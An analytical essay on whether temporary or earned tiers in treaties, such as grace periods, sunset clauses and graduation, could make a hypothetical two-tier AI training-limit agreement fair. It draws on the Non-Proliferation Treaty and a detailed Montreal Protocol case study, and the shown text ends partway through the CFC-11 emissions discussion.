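# Temporary and earned tiers in unequal treaties: grace periods, graduation, sunset clauses and differentiated duties, and whether they could make a tiered AI agreement fair

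## Background: why treaties treat states unequally, and what a tiered AI agreement would be

A tiered treaty sorts its members into classes, or tiers, and gives each tier its own set of rights or duties. This practice is in tension with the formal equality of states, a founding idea of modern international law. Article 2 of the United Nations Charter bases the organisation on "the sovereign equality of all its Members", so Nauru and China each have one vote in the General Assembly, and a treaty generally binds neither without its consent. Yet the same Charter gives five named states permanent seats on the Security Council and lets each of them veto the Council's substantive decisions.

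Formal equality means that a treaty binds only the states that consent to it, and a state can consent to worse terms than its neighbour's. It may do so because identical terms would produce no treaty, or one that many parties would break. States differ in capacity, and a rule that a well-staffed German regulator can enforce next year may be beyond a ministry with four inspectors. They differ in their share of the harm, and a country that has emitted almost nothing has a fair complaint if it must cut emissions at the same pace as one that has burned coal for two centuries. They also differ in their power to walk away. In 1945 the great powers would not join a United Nations that could act against their will, so the smaller states accepted the veto to bring them in.

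A state can publicly cite its low capacity or its small share of the harm as a reason for lighter duties. Bargaining power explains why a state got better terms, but doesn't show that it deserved them. In practice, these reasons mix. For example, a large, poor country can ask for lighter duties because it is poor, and get them because the treaty would fail without that country.

### Four devices that soften the inequality

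A grace period is a fixed delay before a duty binds certain states. The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which phases out chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, gave developing countries ten extra years. All states eventually have the same kind of duty. The negotiators set the length of the delay in advance, so they have to guess when the slower states will be ready.

A sunset clause ends a rule on a set date or event unless the parties renew it, unlike a grace period, which delays the start of a duty. When China joined the World Trade Organization in 2001, the other members gained the right to restrict imports of particular Chinese goods on easier grounds than they could use against anyone else. That right expired after twelve years.

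A state graduates when it leaves a tier because it has met a criterion, such as one for income or performance. Botswana graduated in 1994 from the United Nations list of least developed countries (LDCs), the poorest and most vulnerable states. The tier remained for the countries still on the list.

Common but differentiated responsibilities (CBDR) is the principle that all states share a duty but owe different amounts, depending on their contribution to the harm and their capacity. Under the 1992 United Nations climate convention, developed countries agreed to take the lead in cutting emissions. Trade law has a related principle, special and differential treatment (SDT), which covers the World Trade Organization provisions that give developing countries longer deadlines, lighter commitments or better access to markets. Neither principle has a built-in expiry date, so negotiators who want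 one have to add it.

### Relief for the weaker and privilege for the stronger

The tiers in the ozone, climate and LDC examples all provide relief for the weaker, giving poorer or less capable states lighter or later duties. Other tiers provide privilege for the stronger, letting leading states do what the others may not. Examples are the Security Council veto and the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, under which five recognised nuclear powers keep weapons that all the other parties agree not to have.

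The difference matters most when a tier is due to end. Suppose the parties planned to close a tier in 2035 but cannot agree on what follows. If the tier was relief, poorer states keep their lighter duties for longer and everyone else carries the burden. If it was a privilege, the leading states keep doing what others may not. Leading states are usually the best placed to cause a delay, since they hold the technology and often a blocking vote, whereas a poor country that wants to prolong its relief has to persuade others. A good record for grace periods is therefore fairly weak evidence that powerful states would give up a privilege on time, because the states that had to take on new duties were less able to delay.

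Four questions bring this out for any tier:

- What triggers its end: a date, a criterion or a decision?
- What is the default, meaning what happens to the tier if the parties decide nothing? It either lapses or continues.
- Who decides?
- Who gains from delay?

The right to impose special restrictions on Chinese goods lapsed by default on a set date in 2013, without anyone having to decide to end it. Importing countries with worried manufacturers might have liked more time, but they could not have extended the right without China's agreement. The veto, by contrast, continues by default, and the Charter sets no date or criterion for ending it. Abolishing it would require an amendment ratified by two thirds of the members, including all five permanent members, so any one of the five can block abolition for as long as it likes.

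### A model two-tier AI agreement

Any AI agreement of this kind needs a line between ordinary and restricted systems. Regulators could base it on compute, the amount of calculation used to train a model, which they can count in floating-point operations (single arithmetic steps). Models trained with more compute tend to be more capable, and the chips that supply it are physical objects from a concentrated supply chain, so inspectors can look for them. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) reviewed proposals with limits from 10^21 to 10^25 operations, a ten-thousandfold range. The alternative is a capability limit, based on what a system can do. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* proposes that developers pass successive capability thresholds only after showing that sufficient safeguards are in place.

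In a hypothetical agreement with forty parties, two or three states form the upper tier. They can license companies to train systems above the limit on their own territory, while international inspectors audit the models and the laboratories' security and can order a pause. The remaining states form the lower tier. They promise that nobody will train a system above the limit on their soil, and they open their large data centres to inspection. In return, they get access to the upper tier's models on agreed terms, and aid such as money, help with testing and computing power for their own smaller systems. The agreement might also contain a relaxation condition, which loosens the limits once it is met, such as proof that independent auditors can reliably detect a dangerous model before its release.

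This agreement is hypothetical, though most of its parts have been proposed before. The thresholds in the proposals that Scholefield and colleagues reviewed apply to the size of models rather than to states. Several of those proposals would reserve the largest training runs for a joint international laboratory. That would remove the upper tier of states and require the incumbents (the states and companies that already build the most capable systems) to give up their lead.

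The model agreement lets incumbents keep what it restricts for their competitors, so it privileges the stronger states. The access and aid promised to the weaker states are compensation for that restriction, though they resemble relief, and the upper tier has to deliver them. Incumbents therefore benefit if the restriction outlasts its purpose, and also if they deliver the compensation late.

If training above the limit really does put everyone at risk, people in the lower tier also benefit from keeping the limit until the safeguards work. But incumbents can then cite a real danger to justify a delay that suits them, and outsiders will struggle to tell how much of the motive is safety and how much is self-interest, a problem that customs tariffs rarely pose.

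The effect of a compute limit also changes over time, even if the number stays the same, because better algorithms reduce the compute that a given capability requires. The proposals therefore generally provide for periodic revision, in one case at a yearly meeting of the parties. If the requirement halved every year, a limit of 10^25 operations would, three years after signature, permit systems that would have needed 8 × 10^25 at the start. Leaving the number alone would thus loosen the restriction on the lower tier, while cutting it to keep dangerous systems out of reach would forbid that tier smaller and smaller training runs. So the body that sets the number has considerable influence over how far apart the tiers are, even if the treaty has no provision for a change of status.

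### The position in December 2026

No such agreement exists in December 2026, and there is no public sign that governments are negotiating one.

The United States and China, the obvious candidates for an upper tier, are discussing something much more limited than a tiered agreement. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, reported the start of the exchange in September ("super intelligence" is President Trump's preferred name for AI). The official statements quoted in ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) cover an exchange of views on risks and benefits and a channel for reporting incidents. Before the two presidents met in Shenzhen in November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described the aims of the talks. According to Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary*, these included shared practices for testing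 advanced models and keeping human judgment in control, but not limits on training.

Trump's position makes a treaty unlikely. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports his declaration that the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation", although an opinion article, il Giornale's *Il freno d’emergenza dell’Ia*, describes him as open to common guardrails with China soon afterwards. Bessent said that the two presidents had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions, but VOA noted that no written statement from the meeting contains that understanding. A deal between these two governments alone would have no lower tier, because no other state would have accepted one.

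Other governments have produced declarations. Nine heads of state and government and nine companies signed the *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (Government.nl, 2026) on 9 November. The United States and China did not sign, though the US Treasury Secretary took part in the meeting, according to ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas* (2026). The signatories promise a common framework for evaluating the most advanced models and better reporting of incidents. Their responsibilities vary by role. Developers disclose the known risks of their models, while policymakers work on liability and protect whistleblowers. The text contains no compute limit and no classes of states.

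Two weeks later, at a summit in Bridgetown, Barbados, UN Secretary-General António Guterres called on states to "begin discussions" on a multilateral framework for managing AI risks, according to the UN's account in allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026). He wants the framework within a year, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). The summit produced a political appeal, and Berliner Zeitung's *„Größter Machttransfer in der Geschichte der Menschheit* found no evidence of commitments from Washington or Beijing. Guterres has also proposed a fund to build AI capacity in poorer countries, with a target of about three billion dollars in initial pledges, but the closing declaration names no donors.

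Participants at Bridgetown asked for something rather like the compensation in the model agreement, but without the restriction. They proposed regional pools of graphics processing units, the chips that run AI systems, so that every country would have a basic level of computing power. Xinhua reported that Mia Mottley, the prime minister of Barbados, said all countries should have the chance to develop, test and use their own AI systems on terms they choose. If she meant to include the most advanced systems, her principle rules out a lower tier of countries that agree not to build them.

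Two further initiatives could eventually become treaties. In September, Singapore's foreign minister proposed a framework convention on AI safety at the UN General Assembly (Garekar 2026, *Singapore proposes a UN framework convention on AI safety*). Under a framework convention, as Villalobos and Maas describe it in *Beyond a Piecemeal Approach*, states first accept loosely specified obligations and then fill them in through protocols. Tiers could be added in those protocols, long after states have signed the general text. Britain plans to use its G20 presidency in 2027 to seek a "Manchester" accord on human control of AI, which is so far only a proposal, according to the Emirati newspaper البيان (*العالم أمام نقطة تحول.. بريطانيا تسعى لكبح تطور الذكاء الاصطناعي*).

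The Council of Europe opened a binding convention on AI, human rights and democracy for signature in 2024, but it does not cap training. Diplomats have discussed autonomous weapons, a narrower subject, for more than a decade. In November 2026 states agreed to continue those talks until 2028 but did not commit to binding rules, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (2026). That is a bad sign for any treaty that the military powers dislike. The UN has scheduled an informal General Assembly plenary for 15 December and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance for May 2027, according to Biometric Update's *Who sets the rules for AI agent identity and accountability?*, but neither is a treaty negotiation.

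States already have unequal access to AI, even without a tiered treaty. The United States restricts China's access to high-end chips. In June 2026 it also ordered Anthropic, a leading American developer, to suspend foreign nationals' access to two of its models. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone for 18 days, Biometric Update reported. Foreign governments had no vote on when the directive would end. A tiered agreement should therefore be compared with restrictions like these as well as with equal treatment.

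Governments in developing countries may still see little difference between the two. Renata Dwan helped negotiate the Global Digital Compact, the UN's 2024 agreement on digital cooperation. She told Goldberg, in *The Evolution of AI Diplomacy at the UN*, that some developing countries had asked whether "safety" was a way to keep them from the technology, and had suspected that another non-proliferation treaty was in the making.

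## What the apartheid charge claims, and what a remedy must do

Those who fear another non-proliferation treaty already have a slogan, "nuclear apartheid". In *Against Nuclear Apartheid*, Jaswant Singh (1998), then an adviser to the Indian prime minister, defended India's nuclear tests of that May. He objected that some states enjoyed nuclear protection and others did not, which he called "a sort of international nuclear apartheid". The phrase was already in use. *Dispel South Asia's Nuclear Cloud*, published in The Christian Science Monitor in February 1998, applied it to American sanctions on Pakistan, and Palat (1998), in *How Asian tests reveal ‘nuclear apartheid’*, used it in a New Zealand newspaper in June.

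A critic in Himal, a South Asian magazine, replied that such principled arguments had nothing to do with India's decision to test. That may be so, but a government can press a sound complaint for bad reasons. Applied to any tiered treaty, the complaint rests on five premises:

1. Status: the line between the tiers follows a state's status or a past date, whatever its conduct.
2. Exit: states below the line cannot rise above it.
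3. Authorship: the states above the line drew it.
4. Payment: the states above the line owe or pay little in return.
5. Interest: the line benefits the states above it in ways that go beyond its stated purpose.

The apartheid charge depends mostly on status and exit. If a state can change its tier by behaving differently, or by waiting for a known date, the treaty may be a bad bargain but it doesn't lock any state into a tier. Authorship, payment and interest make a fixed tier harder to defend, and a state could reasonably complain about any of them even if it could move up.

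### The premises in nuclear and AI politics

The Non-Proliferation Treaty clearly illustrates the status premise. It defines a nuclear-weapon state as one that had "manufactured and exploded" a nuclear device "prior to 1 January 1967" (Gesetzblatt der DDR, East Germany's law gazette, 1969). China qualified because it had tested in October 1964. India first tested in 1974 and could not qualify, whatever it did afterwards. The date had passed before the treaty opened for signature in 1968, so no government could read the text and then act to meet the condition.

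Using a past date can be defended, though, because if the treaty had promised recognition to any state that exploded a bomb, it would have given governments a reason to build one. Similarly, an AI agreement that promised upper-tier status to every state that trains a model above the limit by 2028 would set off a rush of large training runs. Exploding a bomb is also conduct, but it doesn't show that a state can safely be trusted with bombs. So the status premise is best read as a complaint that the line is drawn without regard to conduct relevant to the danger, such as how well a state secures what it has.

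Singh argued that the treaty's indefinite extension in 1995 had made its recognition of five arsenals irreversible. A dissatisfied party can withdraw, but this releases it from its promise without moving it into the recognised group. Critics of AI governance fear a similar permanence. Mail & Guardian's *Geopolitical realignment and the Global South AI divide* (2026) warns of a "rigid, permanent hierarchy", noting that only 32 countries host advanced specialised data centres and that Latin America and Africa together have less than 3 per cent of the world's computing capacity. These figures show that computing power is concentrated now, but not that it will stay that way, and no treaty keeps it concentrated. A tiered agreement would add a legal barrier to the existing economic one, which would remain even if the legal barrier were later lifted.

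The authorship premise is harder to establish in the nuclear case. The United States and the Soviet Union wrote the main drafts, but other governments won changes, including the article on disarmament. The General Assembly then endorsed the text by 95 votes to 4, with 21 abstentions, according to the notes to *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons* (1969). The list of votes published by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) shows that India abstained, but so did France, which the 1967 date placed in the upper tier. Most of the states in the lower tier therefore voted for the treaty. Their votes count for something, but voting on a finished text gives a government much less influence than helping to draft it.

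The states with the strongest claim to help write AI rules have begun to press it before any treaty exists. South Centre's *Statement to the First Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2026), from an intergovernmental organisation of developing countries, insists that a handful of large economies cannot decide AI governance alone. The Tribune's *AI rules cannot be a US-China duopoly* describes a September call by leaders from 20 countries and the European Union for mandatory testing and a possible UN standard-setting body. Neither the United States nor China signed, and the newspaper warns that their bilateral dialogue could become an effort to set rules for everyone else. India, Japan, South Korea and Britain did not sign either, so the likely members of a lower tier have no common position to negotiate from.

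Whether the upper tier compensates the lower one depends on what it delivers as well as on what the treaty says. Article VI of the Non-Proliferation Treaty commits the parties to negotiate on disarmament in good faith, but sets no deadline and no number of weapons to be eliminated. Singh complained that the nuclear powers "preach to the have-nots to have even less" while keeping their own weapons. The upper tier may also find it easy to take back what it does provide. The Pakistani essay *From Atoms for Peace to AI for Allies* (2026) compares American nuclear assistance with today's access to AI models, and describes the knowledge in both cases as leased, with the lessor free to evict the tenant.

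On interest, Singh accused the nuclear powers of using their weapons as "an international currency of force and power", a benefit that preventing proliferation doesn't require. Chinese state media now make a comparable accusation about AI. *In great powers’ AI race, New Delhi’s place will depend on capabilities*, in The Indian Express, describes how Global Times responded when Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called in September for the leading developers to slow down. Global Times read the proposal as a plan to restrict China, widen the gap and then negotiate a mutual slowdown from a position of strength. That is an inference about motive, and the newspaper has its own loyalties. China would also probably be in the upper tier of the model agreement, so poorer states could make the same accusation against it.

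The formal line between tiers may matter less than alliances with upper-tier states. Singh counted Japan, South Korea and Australasia as protected because the American arsenal covers them, although the treaty classes them as non-nuclear. He placed only Africa and southern Asia outside that protection. Access to AI could also depend on alliances. American officials told allies at the G7 that the most advanced models would go to "trusted partners", according to The Indian Express' *Don’t bet on an AI trickle-down*. Favoured allies in a lower tier might then have nearly everything the upper tier has, while other states with the same treaty obligations have very little.

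### Which devices remove which premises

| Device | Status | Exit | Authorship | Payment | Interest |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sunset clause | no | yes | no | no | no |
| Graduation | yes | yes | no | no | no |
| Differentiated duties | no | no | no | yes | partly |
| Joint drafting | no | no | yes | no | no |

A sunset clause removes the premise that the lower tier has no exit only if the tier lapses by default. If the upper tier can renew the restriction by its own vote, the lower tier has only a review date. Until the restriction ends, the agreement still divides the tiers on the same basis as when it was signed.

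Graduation gives a state a way out of its tier and ties that tier to something the state does. But the criterion has to be one that a state can meet by its own efforts, such as securing its data centres to a set standard, and not one like having the confidence of the existing members. The usual examples of graduation also don't test the states already in the top tier. In development finance, rich countries don't have to prove that they are rich. If an AI agreement makes Brazil pass a safety inspection before it trains a large model, while the United States keeps its place because it was there first, the United States still holds its tier by status. Incumbents would have to pass the same inspection, and lose their licence if they failed.

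Differentiated duties bear on payment if they fall on the upper tier. Members of the lower tier would welcome lighter reporting, but the upper tier would give up almost nothing by granting it. The upper tier has to owe something substantial, such as money, access to models or stricter inspection of its own laboratories. Such duties also partly meet the interest premise, because they reduce the gain from holding the privilege. They can't remove that gain entirely, since a state might willingly accept them in return for a lead that it values ten times as much.

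A grace period removes none of the five. It would only delay the model agreement's ban on large training runs for the lower tier.

Joint drafting is the only device in the table that changes who writes the terms. Incumbents can write an expiry date or a graduation criterion by themselves and present it to everybody else. The Group of 77, a large coalition of developing countries, asks for a meaningful role in shaping AI governance. To remove the premise of the apartheid charge, that role would have to include the power to change the line between tiers before signature. But forty drafters will take longer than two, and the upper tier may refuse terms that the others prefer.

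### Does an end date make an inequality fair?

Defenders of a temporary tier might say that nobody has a lasting complaint, because everybody ends up equal. Philosophers have examined a similar idea about people, and the common view, called complete lives egalitarianism, is that equality concerns how people's lives go overall. On that view, a policy that gives cheap university places only to the young is unobjectionable, since everyone is young once.

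In *Equality and Time* (1989), Dennis McKerlie attacked that view with cases in which people change places. In one, two castes swap positions every twenty years, so that each dominates the other for equal periods. Their lives are equal overall, yet most people find the society appalling. McKerlie concluded that inequality between people at the same moment matters in itself, and that reversing it later doesn't cancel it. If we add up the inequality in each period, the reversal increases the total.

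The length of a period then becomes a problem, as a diagram by Larry Temkin helps to show. Suppose one person is better off than another over each twenty-year period, but worse off in the second decade of each. Whether the other person has a claim to help depends on whether we use twenty-year or ten-year periods, and it is hard to say why either length is right. Kappel, in *Equality, Priority, and Time*, denies that such cases should make us revise lifetime equality, and attributes our unease to a concern for whoever is badly off.

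Bidadanure (2016), in *Making sense of age-group justice*, gives an explanation that suits treaties better. She thinks fairness in distributing goods concerns whole lives, since people's earlier choices and advantages affect what they are owed now. But she also thinks there is a separate, relational kind of equality, which domination and exclusion violate for as long as they last. The castes are wrong because one group has power over the other, even if the groups take turns.

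Tiers in a treaty, however, don't swap places. When a sunset clause takes effect, the lower tier gets the same rights as the upper tier, but it never gets a decade with more rights than the upper tier. So the lifetime view, which excuses the castes because they swap places, doesn't excuse an expired privilege unless the lower tier gets something extra to make up for the wait.

Suppose states A and B each get 10 units of benefit a year from AI when they sign an agreement. B promises not to train advanced systems for ten years, and its annual benefit stays at 10. A keeps training them, and its annual benefit rises by one unit each year, reaching 20 in the tenth. When the restriction lapses as promised, A has collected 155 units over the decade and B has collected 100.

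Suppose B becomes equal to A immediately and stays equal. On McKerlie's view, B then has no claim for the years when it had less, because the view doesn't require compensation for past inequality. But B's total over the whole period is still 55 units lower than A's, and A would have to transfer 27.5 units to make the totals equal.

B is unlikely to draw level so quickly. If it starts from 10 and also gains one unit a year, it stays 10 units behind A indefinitely. After ten years of identical rules, its total shortfall has grown from 55 units to 155. If growth compounds, the gap itself widens. Suppose both states grow at about 7 per cent a year once they are free to train. In the second decade A goes from 20 to 40 and B from 10 to 20, so the gap doubles. *Don't bet on an AI trickle-down* argues that AI does compound, since its outputs feed back as inputs, but the article offers no measurements.

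These numbers are invented, and the real outcome could be better for B. Followers often catch up with less effort by copying, and B would do better than 10 if A shared its models during the wait. B may also be safer with the restriction than without any agreement. That gives B a good reason to sign, but A gets the same safety plus a lead, so it doesn't explain why B should bear the burden. South Africa shows that the effects of legal inequality can outlast the laws themselves. Wits University's *Could AI create a new form of inequality in South Africa?* (2026) observes that the legacy of apartheid persists in unequal access to education, healthcare and work, more than thirty years after majority rule.

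Bidadanure's account is about people rather than states, and *Age Justice in a Globalized World* points out that it leaves out global justice altogether, so applying it to treaties is an extrapolation. States also have no natural lifespan, so a negotiator for A could make almost any delay appear fair by choosing a long enough horizon. A ten-year wait looks trivial over a century. But someone in B who is 25 at signature will be 35 when the restriction ends, and a researcher of 55 may never work on an advanced system at home. It therefore seems better to judge the delay by what the people alive during it lose.

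### Objections to the charge, and replies

Many people will object to the word "apartheid". Apartheid was a system of racial rule within one country, which Wits University says shaped "who was seen, heard and recognised as fully human". The Rome Statute of the International Criminal Court defines the crime of apartheid by inhumane acts that maintain one racial group's domination over another. A government that signs a treaty limiting AI training runs has consented to the limit, can normally withdraw, and keeps its vote at the UN. In the model agreement, the lower tier would also include Germany and Japan.

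I think this objection is right about the word "apartheid" but barely affects the five premises. A restriction on Kenya is in practice a restriction on Kenyans, and the comparison would look less strained if the favoured allies in the lower tier were all rich and the others mostly former colonies. But critics and defenders can settle whether the line between tiers depends on conduct, and whether anyone can leave, without agreeing on what to call the arrangement.

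Other critics think that expiry dates concede too much, because temporary subordination is still subordination. The caste example supports them, since twenty years under somebody else's control is an injury even if freedom follows. How far this applies to a tiered AI agreement depends on what the upper tier can do to the lower one in the meantime. A ban on training above a fixed limit, with inspectors who apply it to everyone in the lower tier, restricts a state without giving another state arbitrary power over it. If that state's hospitals then run on the upper tier's models, and the upper tier can switch them off in a trade dispute, the relationship is much closer to domination. Guaranteed access, which the supplier can withdraw only for stated reasons and after an independent ruling, would considerably reduce this power, which an expiry date leaves untouched while the tiers last.

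The opposing argument is that an emergency doesn't require equality. If a badly handled training run could kill everyone, the priority is to have as few such runs as possible, and arguing over fairness wastes time. This is partly right. A health officer may quarantine a traveller without consulting her or showing that she did anything wrong. Real danger can therefore excuse failures on status and authorship for a short time.

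The danger is a reason to restrict training, but it doesn't by itself show that American and Chinese companies should be exempt. A ban for everyone, or a single joint laboratory, would also respond to the emergency, so incumbents need a separate argument for their exemption, perhaps that they would refuse any other deal. Even if the restrictions are like a quarantine, a quarantine ends when the infection risk does, and the authorities ought to feed the person they confine. It therefore still matters whether restricted countries have a way out and are compensated. A government that thinks the rule is designed to enrich the incumbents also has less reason to sign it or to report a violation, which makes the emergency harder to manage.

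### Five tests for a tiered agreement

1. Status: does a state's tier depend on present conduct that bears on the danger, and must upper-tier states meet the same standard to keep their place?
2. Exit: can a lower-tier state point to a date, or to a criterion within its reach, that will end the restriction even if an upper-tier state objects?
3. Authorship: could the states below the line change its terms before they signed, and do they have a vote when the parties revise it?
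4. Payment: does the upper tier owe specific duties with deadlines, large enough to cover what the wait costs the lower tier, and is there a penalty for non-delivery?
5. Interest: if the danger disappeared, would the upper tier still profit from keeping the line, and do the terms take most of that profit away?

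## A fixed delay: the Montreal Protocol's grace period for developing countries

A grace period alone passes none of these tests. The best-known example, in the Montreal Protocol, came with money, trade restrictions and voting rights, and it delayed a duty that rich countries had to meet first. The protocol mainly targeted chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases once common in refrigerators, spray cans and insulating foam. Rich countries had used most of them. Poorer countries used little but expected to need far more refrigeration, and the ozone layer would not recover if that refrigeration used CFCs.

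### Who qualifies for the delay

The current text of *Article 5*, published by the Ozone Secretariat (the Protocol's administrative office), sets two conditions for the grace period. The state must be a developing country, a term the Protocol doesn't define. Its yearly consumption of the main CFCs and halons (fire-extinguishing gases) must also have been below 0.3 kilograms per person, either when the Protocol took effect for it or at some time before 1999.

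A state that qualifies may delay its cuts by ten years "in order to meet its basic domestic needs". While it waits, its consumption must not exceed 0.3 kilograms per person. The baseline for its cuts is its average consumption in 1995–1997 or 0.3 kilograms per person, whichever is lower. The Ozone Secretariat's *Handbook for the Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1993) defines consumption as production plus imports minus exports, with each substance weighted by how much ozone it destroys.

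A country of 100 million people, for example, can use up to 30,000 tonnes a year during the delay. If it averages 20,000 tonnes in 1995–1997, its annual limit is 20,000 tonnes in 1999, 10,000 in 2005, 3,000 in 2007 and zero in 2010. Because the baseline years lie in the future, a government has some reason to let consumption rise until then, but the ceiling limits how much it can gain by doing so.

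### The two CFC timetables

The parties tightened the schedule several times. In London in 1990 they agreed that developed countries would stop using CFCs by 2000, and in Copenhagen in 1992 they brought that date forward to 1996. Developing countries' ten-year grace period still runs from the London dates.

| Limit on CFC consumption | Developed countries | Article 5 countries |
| --- | --- | --- |
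| Freeze | July 1989, at the 1986 level | July 1999, at the baseline |
| 50% of the starting level | no separate step | 2005 |
| 25% | 1994 | no separate step |
| 15% | no separate step | 2007 |
| Zero, apart from essential uses | 1996 | 2010 |

The ten-year delay thus became a fourteen-year gap at the end. The gap could have shrunk again, because Article 5 required the parties to review by 1995 how the developing countries were doing and whether they had received the money and technology they needed. After that review, the parties kept the London dates.

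Developed countries could also keep producing CFCs after 1996, up to 15 per cent of their 1986 output, to meet the basic needs of Article 5 countries. This gave those countries a legal supply and left some chemical companies with a market.

### The London bargain

The 1987 treaty already contained the ten-year delay, but its promises of help were vague. The original version of the Ozone Secretariat's *Article 5* commits the parties to "facilitate" access to substitutes and aid, without naming a sum or a donor. China and India would not sign on those terms. Even at the ceiling of 0.3 kilograms per person, their two billion people could have used 600,000 tonnes of the controlled chemicals a year, roughly half of world consumption in 1986.

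In London the parties created the Multilateral Fund, which developed countries finance. It pays the "agreed incremental costs" of compliance, meaning the extra cost of switching to a substitute. If a refrigerator factory needs a new production line for $3 million but would have spent $1 million on replacing the old one anyway, the incremental cost is $2 million. The fund's Executive Committee, on which developed and developing countries have equal numbers of seats, has to agree to that figure before the fund pays.

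The London amendment also tied developing countries' duties to financial help. Under a new paragraph of Article 5, their capacity to comply "will depend upon the effective implementation of the financial co-operation" and on the transfer of technology. A country that has taken all practicable steps and still can't comply because the help was inadequate may notify the Secretariat. The parties then decide at their next meeting what to do, and until they do, nobody can start non-compliance proceedings against that country. The duty remains, but the clause gives developing countries some leverage if richer countries fail to pay.

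Developing countries also gained a stronger vote. The 1987 rule required two thirds of the parties voting to agree before the schedule could be tightened, and those parties had to represent at least half of total consumption, so the largest consumers could together block a change. The London amendment replaced the consumption requirement with a majority in each of the two groups. This does much better on the authorship test than a vote on a finished text, because neither group can rewrite the schedule without the other.

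### What the fund has paid

By the end of 2025 the fund had approved $4.38 billion for 10,363 projects in 144 countries, and 87 per cent of the projects were complete. These figures come from the *Assessment of the Funding Requirement for the Replenishment of the Multilateral Fund* (2026) by the Technology and Economic Assessment Panel, the experts who advise the parties. The approved funding averages about $125 million a year over 35 years, a small amount for a global industrial change.

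Donors decide every three years how much to contribute to the fund. The panel estimated a need of $1.230 billion to $1.692 billion for 2027–2029, according to allAfrica's *Rwanda*. In November 2026 the parties met in Kigali and agreed on $695 million, with $360 million in new money and $335 million carried over, allAfrica reported. The total is 57 per cent of the panel's lower figure. The new contributions are nearly a third below the previous period's $525.6 million and, without adjusting for inflation, the lowest since the fund's first three years.

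The cut looks less severe because the fund had not been spending all the money it had. The Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group that wants faster cuts in the controlled chemicals, complained in its *EIA Briefing to the 97th Meeting of the Executive Committee* (2025) that plenty of the current budget remained. According to the agency, the United States instead took the underspending as evidence that the last replenishment had been too high, and argued that the committee was unlikely to approve much more than half of it.

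Whichever of them is right, the developing countries' duties are fixed decades ahead, while the payment is renegotiated every three years. If $695 million proves too little, the clause from London will matter again.

### Kigali splits the group in two

Hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs) replaced CFCs in many refrigerators and air conditioners. They don't harm the ozone layer, but they are powerful greenhouse gases, and in 2016 the parties agreed in Kigali to cut them. The Kigali Amendment gives developing countries two timetables. The idea of separate baselines came from Article 5 countries themselves, according to the Indian magazine Down To Earth.

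| | Baseline years | Freeze | Later limits, as a share of the baseline | Final limit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Most developed countries | 2011–2013 | none | 90% in 2019, 60% in 2024, 30% in 2029, 20% in 2034 | 15% from 2036 |
| Article 5, Group 1 | 2020–2022 | 2024 | 90% in 2029, 70% in 2035, 50% in 2040 | 20% from 2045 |
| Article 5, Group 2 | 2024–2026 | 2028 | 90% in 2032, 80% in 2037, 70% in 2042 | 15% from 2047 |

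Group 2 consists of Bahrain, India, Iran, Iraq, Kuwait, Oman, Pakistan, Qatar, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates. All other Article 5 countries, including China and Brazil, are in Group 1.

Heat explains this division better than poverty does. Qatar is one of the world's richest countries per person, yet its freeze starts four years after Malawi's. People in the Gulf and in India depend heavily on air conditioning, and some substitutes work less well at high temperatures. But the Amendment has a separate exemption for very hot countries, so at least part of the extra time probably reflects bargaining.

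The baselines are also more generous than they look. Hydrochlorofluorocarbons (HCFCs) are an earlier and less harmful replacement for CFCs that the Protocol is also phasing out. The negotiators expected countries to switch from HCFCs to HFCs, so they added 65 per cent of each country's HCFC baseline to its average HFC use. But Article 5 countries' HCFC use had already fallen to an average of 41 per cent of its baseline by 2020–2022, according to the Environmental Investigation Agency.

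Botswana, for example, used HFCs equivalent to about 155,000 tonnes of carbon dioxide a year in 2020–2022, but its baseline is about 390,000. Its proposed limit for 2029 is 15 per cent below that baseline, which is more than twice what it used in 2020–2022. Of the 73 national plans that the fund's committee had approved by late 2025, 61 would allow consumption in 2029 above the 2020–2022 average. The Agency accepts that some growth was part of the deal. But a negotiator who looks only at the dates will misjudge how much a grace period allows.

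### What happened when the deadlines came

According to government-reported data, developing countries had almost entirely stopped using CFCs by the 2010 deadline, apart from exempted uses such as asthma inhalers. Worldwide, the Protocol has phased out 99.5 per cent of all ozone-depleting chemicals, according to KT Press' *Kigali Climate Protocol Faces $1.7 Billion Funding Challenge and Unexplained Industrial Emissions* (2026).

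Article 5 countries have done fairly well on later deadlines too. Their HCFC consumption was about 36 per cent of the baseline in the Environmental Investigation Agency's latest figures, compared with a 2024 limit of 65 per cent. For HFCs, almost all parties have met their first targets, and Article 5 countries' consumption began to fall in 2023, according to the Ozone Secretariat's *The Kigali Amendment* (2026). That was a year before Group 1's freeze, although generous baselines made the first target easy for many. Even so, the Agency found that 14 of the 122 countries with a baseline and recent data had most recently reported consumption above their baseline.

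The most serious breach involved CFC-11, which manufacturers used to make insulating foam. In 2018 Stephen Montzka, an atmospheric chemist at a US government laboratory, and his colleagues reported that global emissions were about 13,000 tonnes a year higher after 2012 than before, an increase of roughly a quarter. Emissions should have been falling, because no country had reported any significant production since 2010. The estimate was uncertain by about 5,000 tonnes either way, but the rise was large enough to suggest new production.

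Matthew Rigby and colleagues traced much of the increase to eastern China in 2019. Using measurements from stations in South Korea and Japan, they estimated that the region had emitted about 7,000 tonnes a year more in 2014–2017 than in 2008–2012, mainly from Shandong and Hebei provinces. This accounted for at least 40 to 60 per cent of the global increase. The stations could not detect emissions from most of the rest of the world well enough to locate the remainder.

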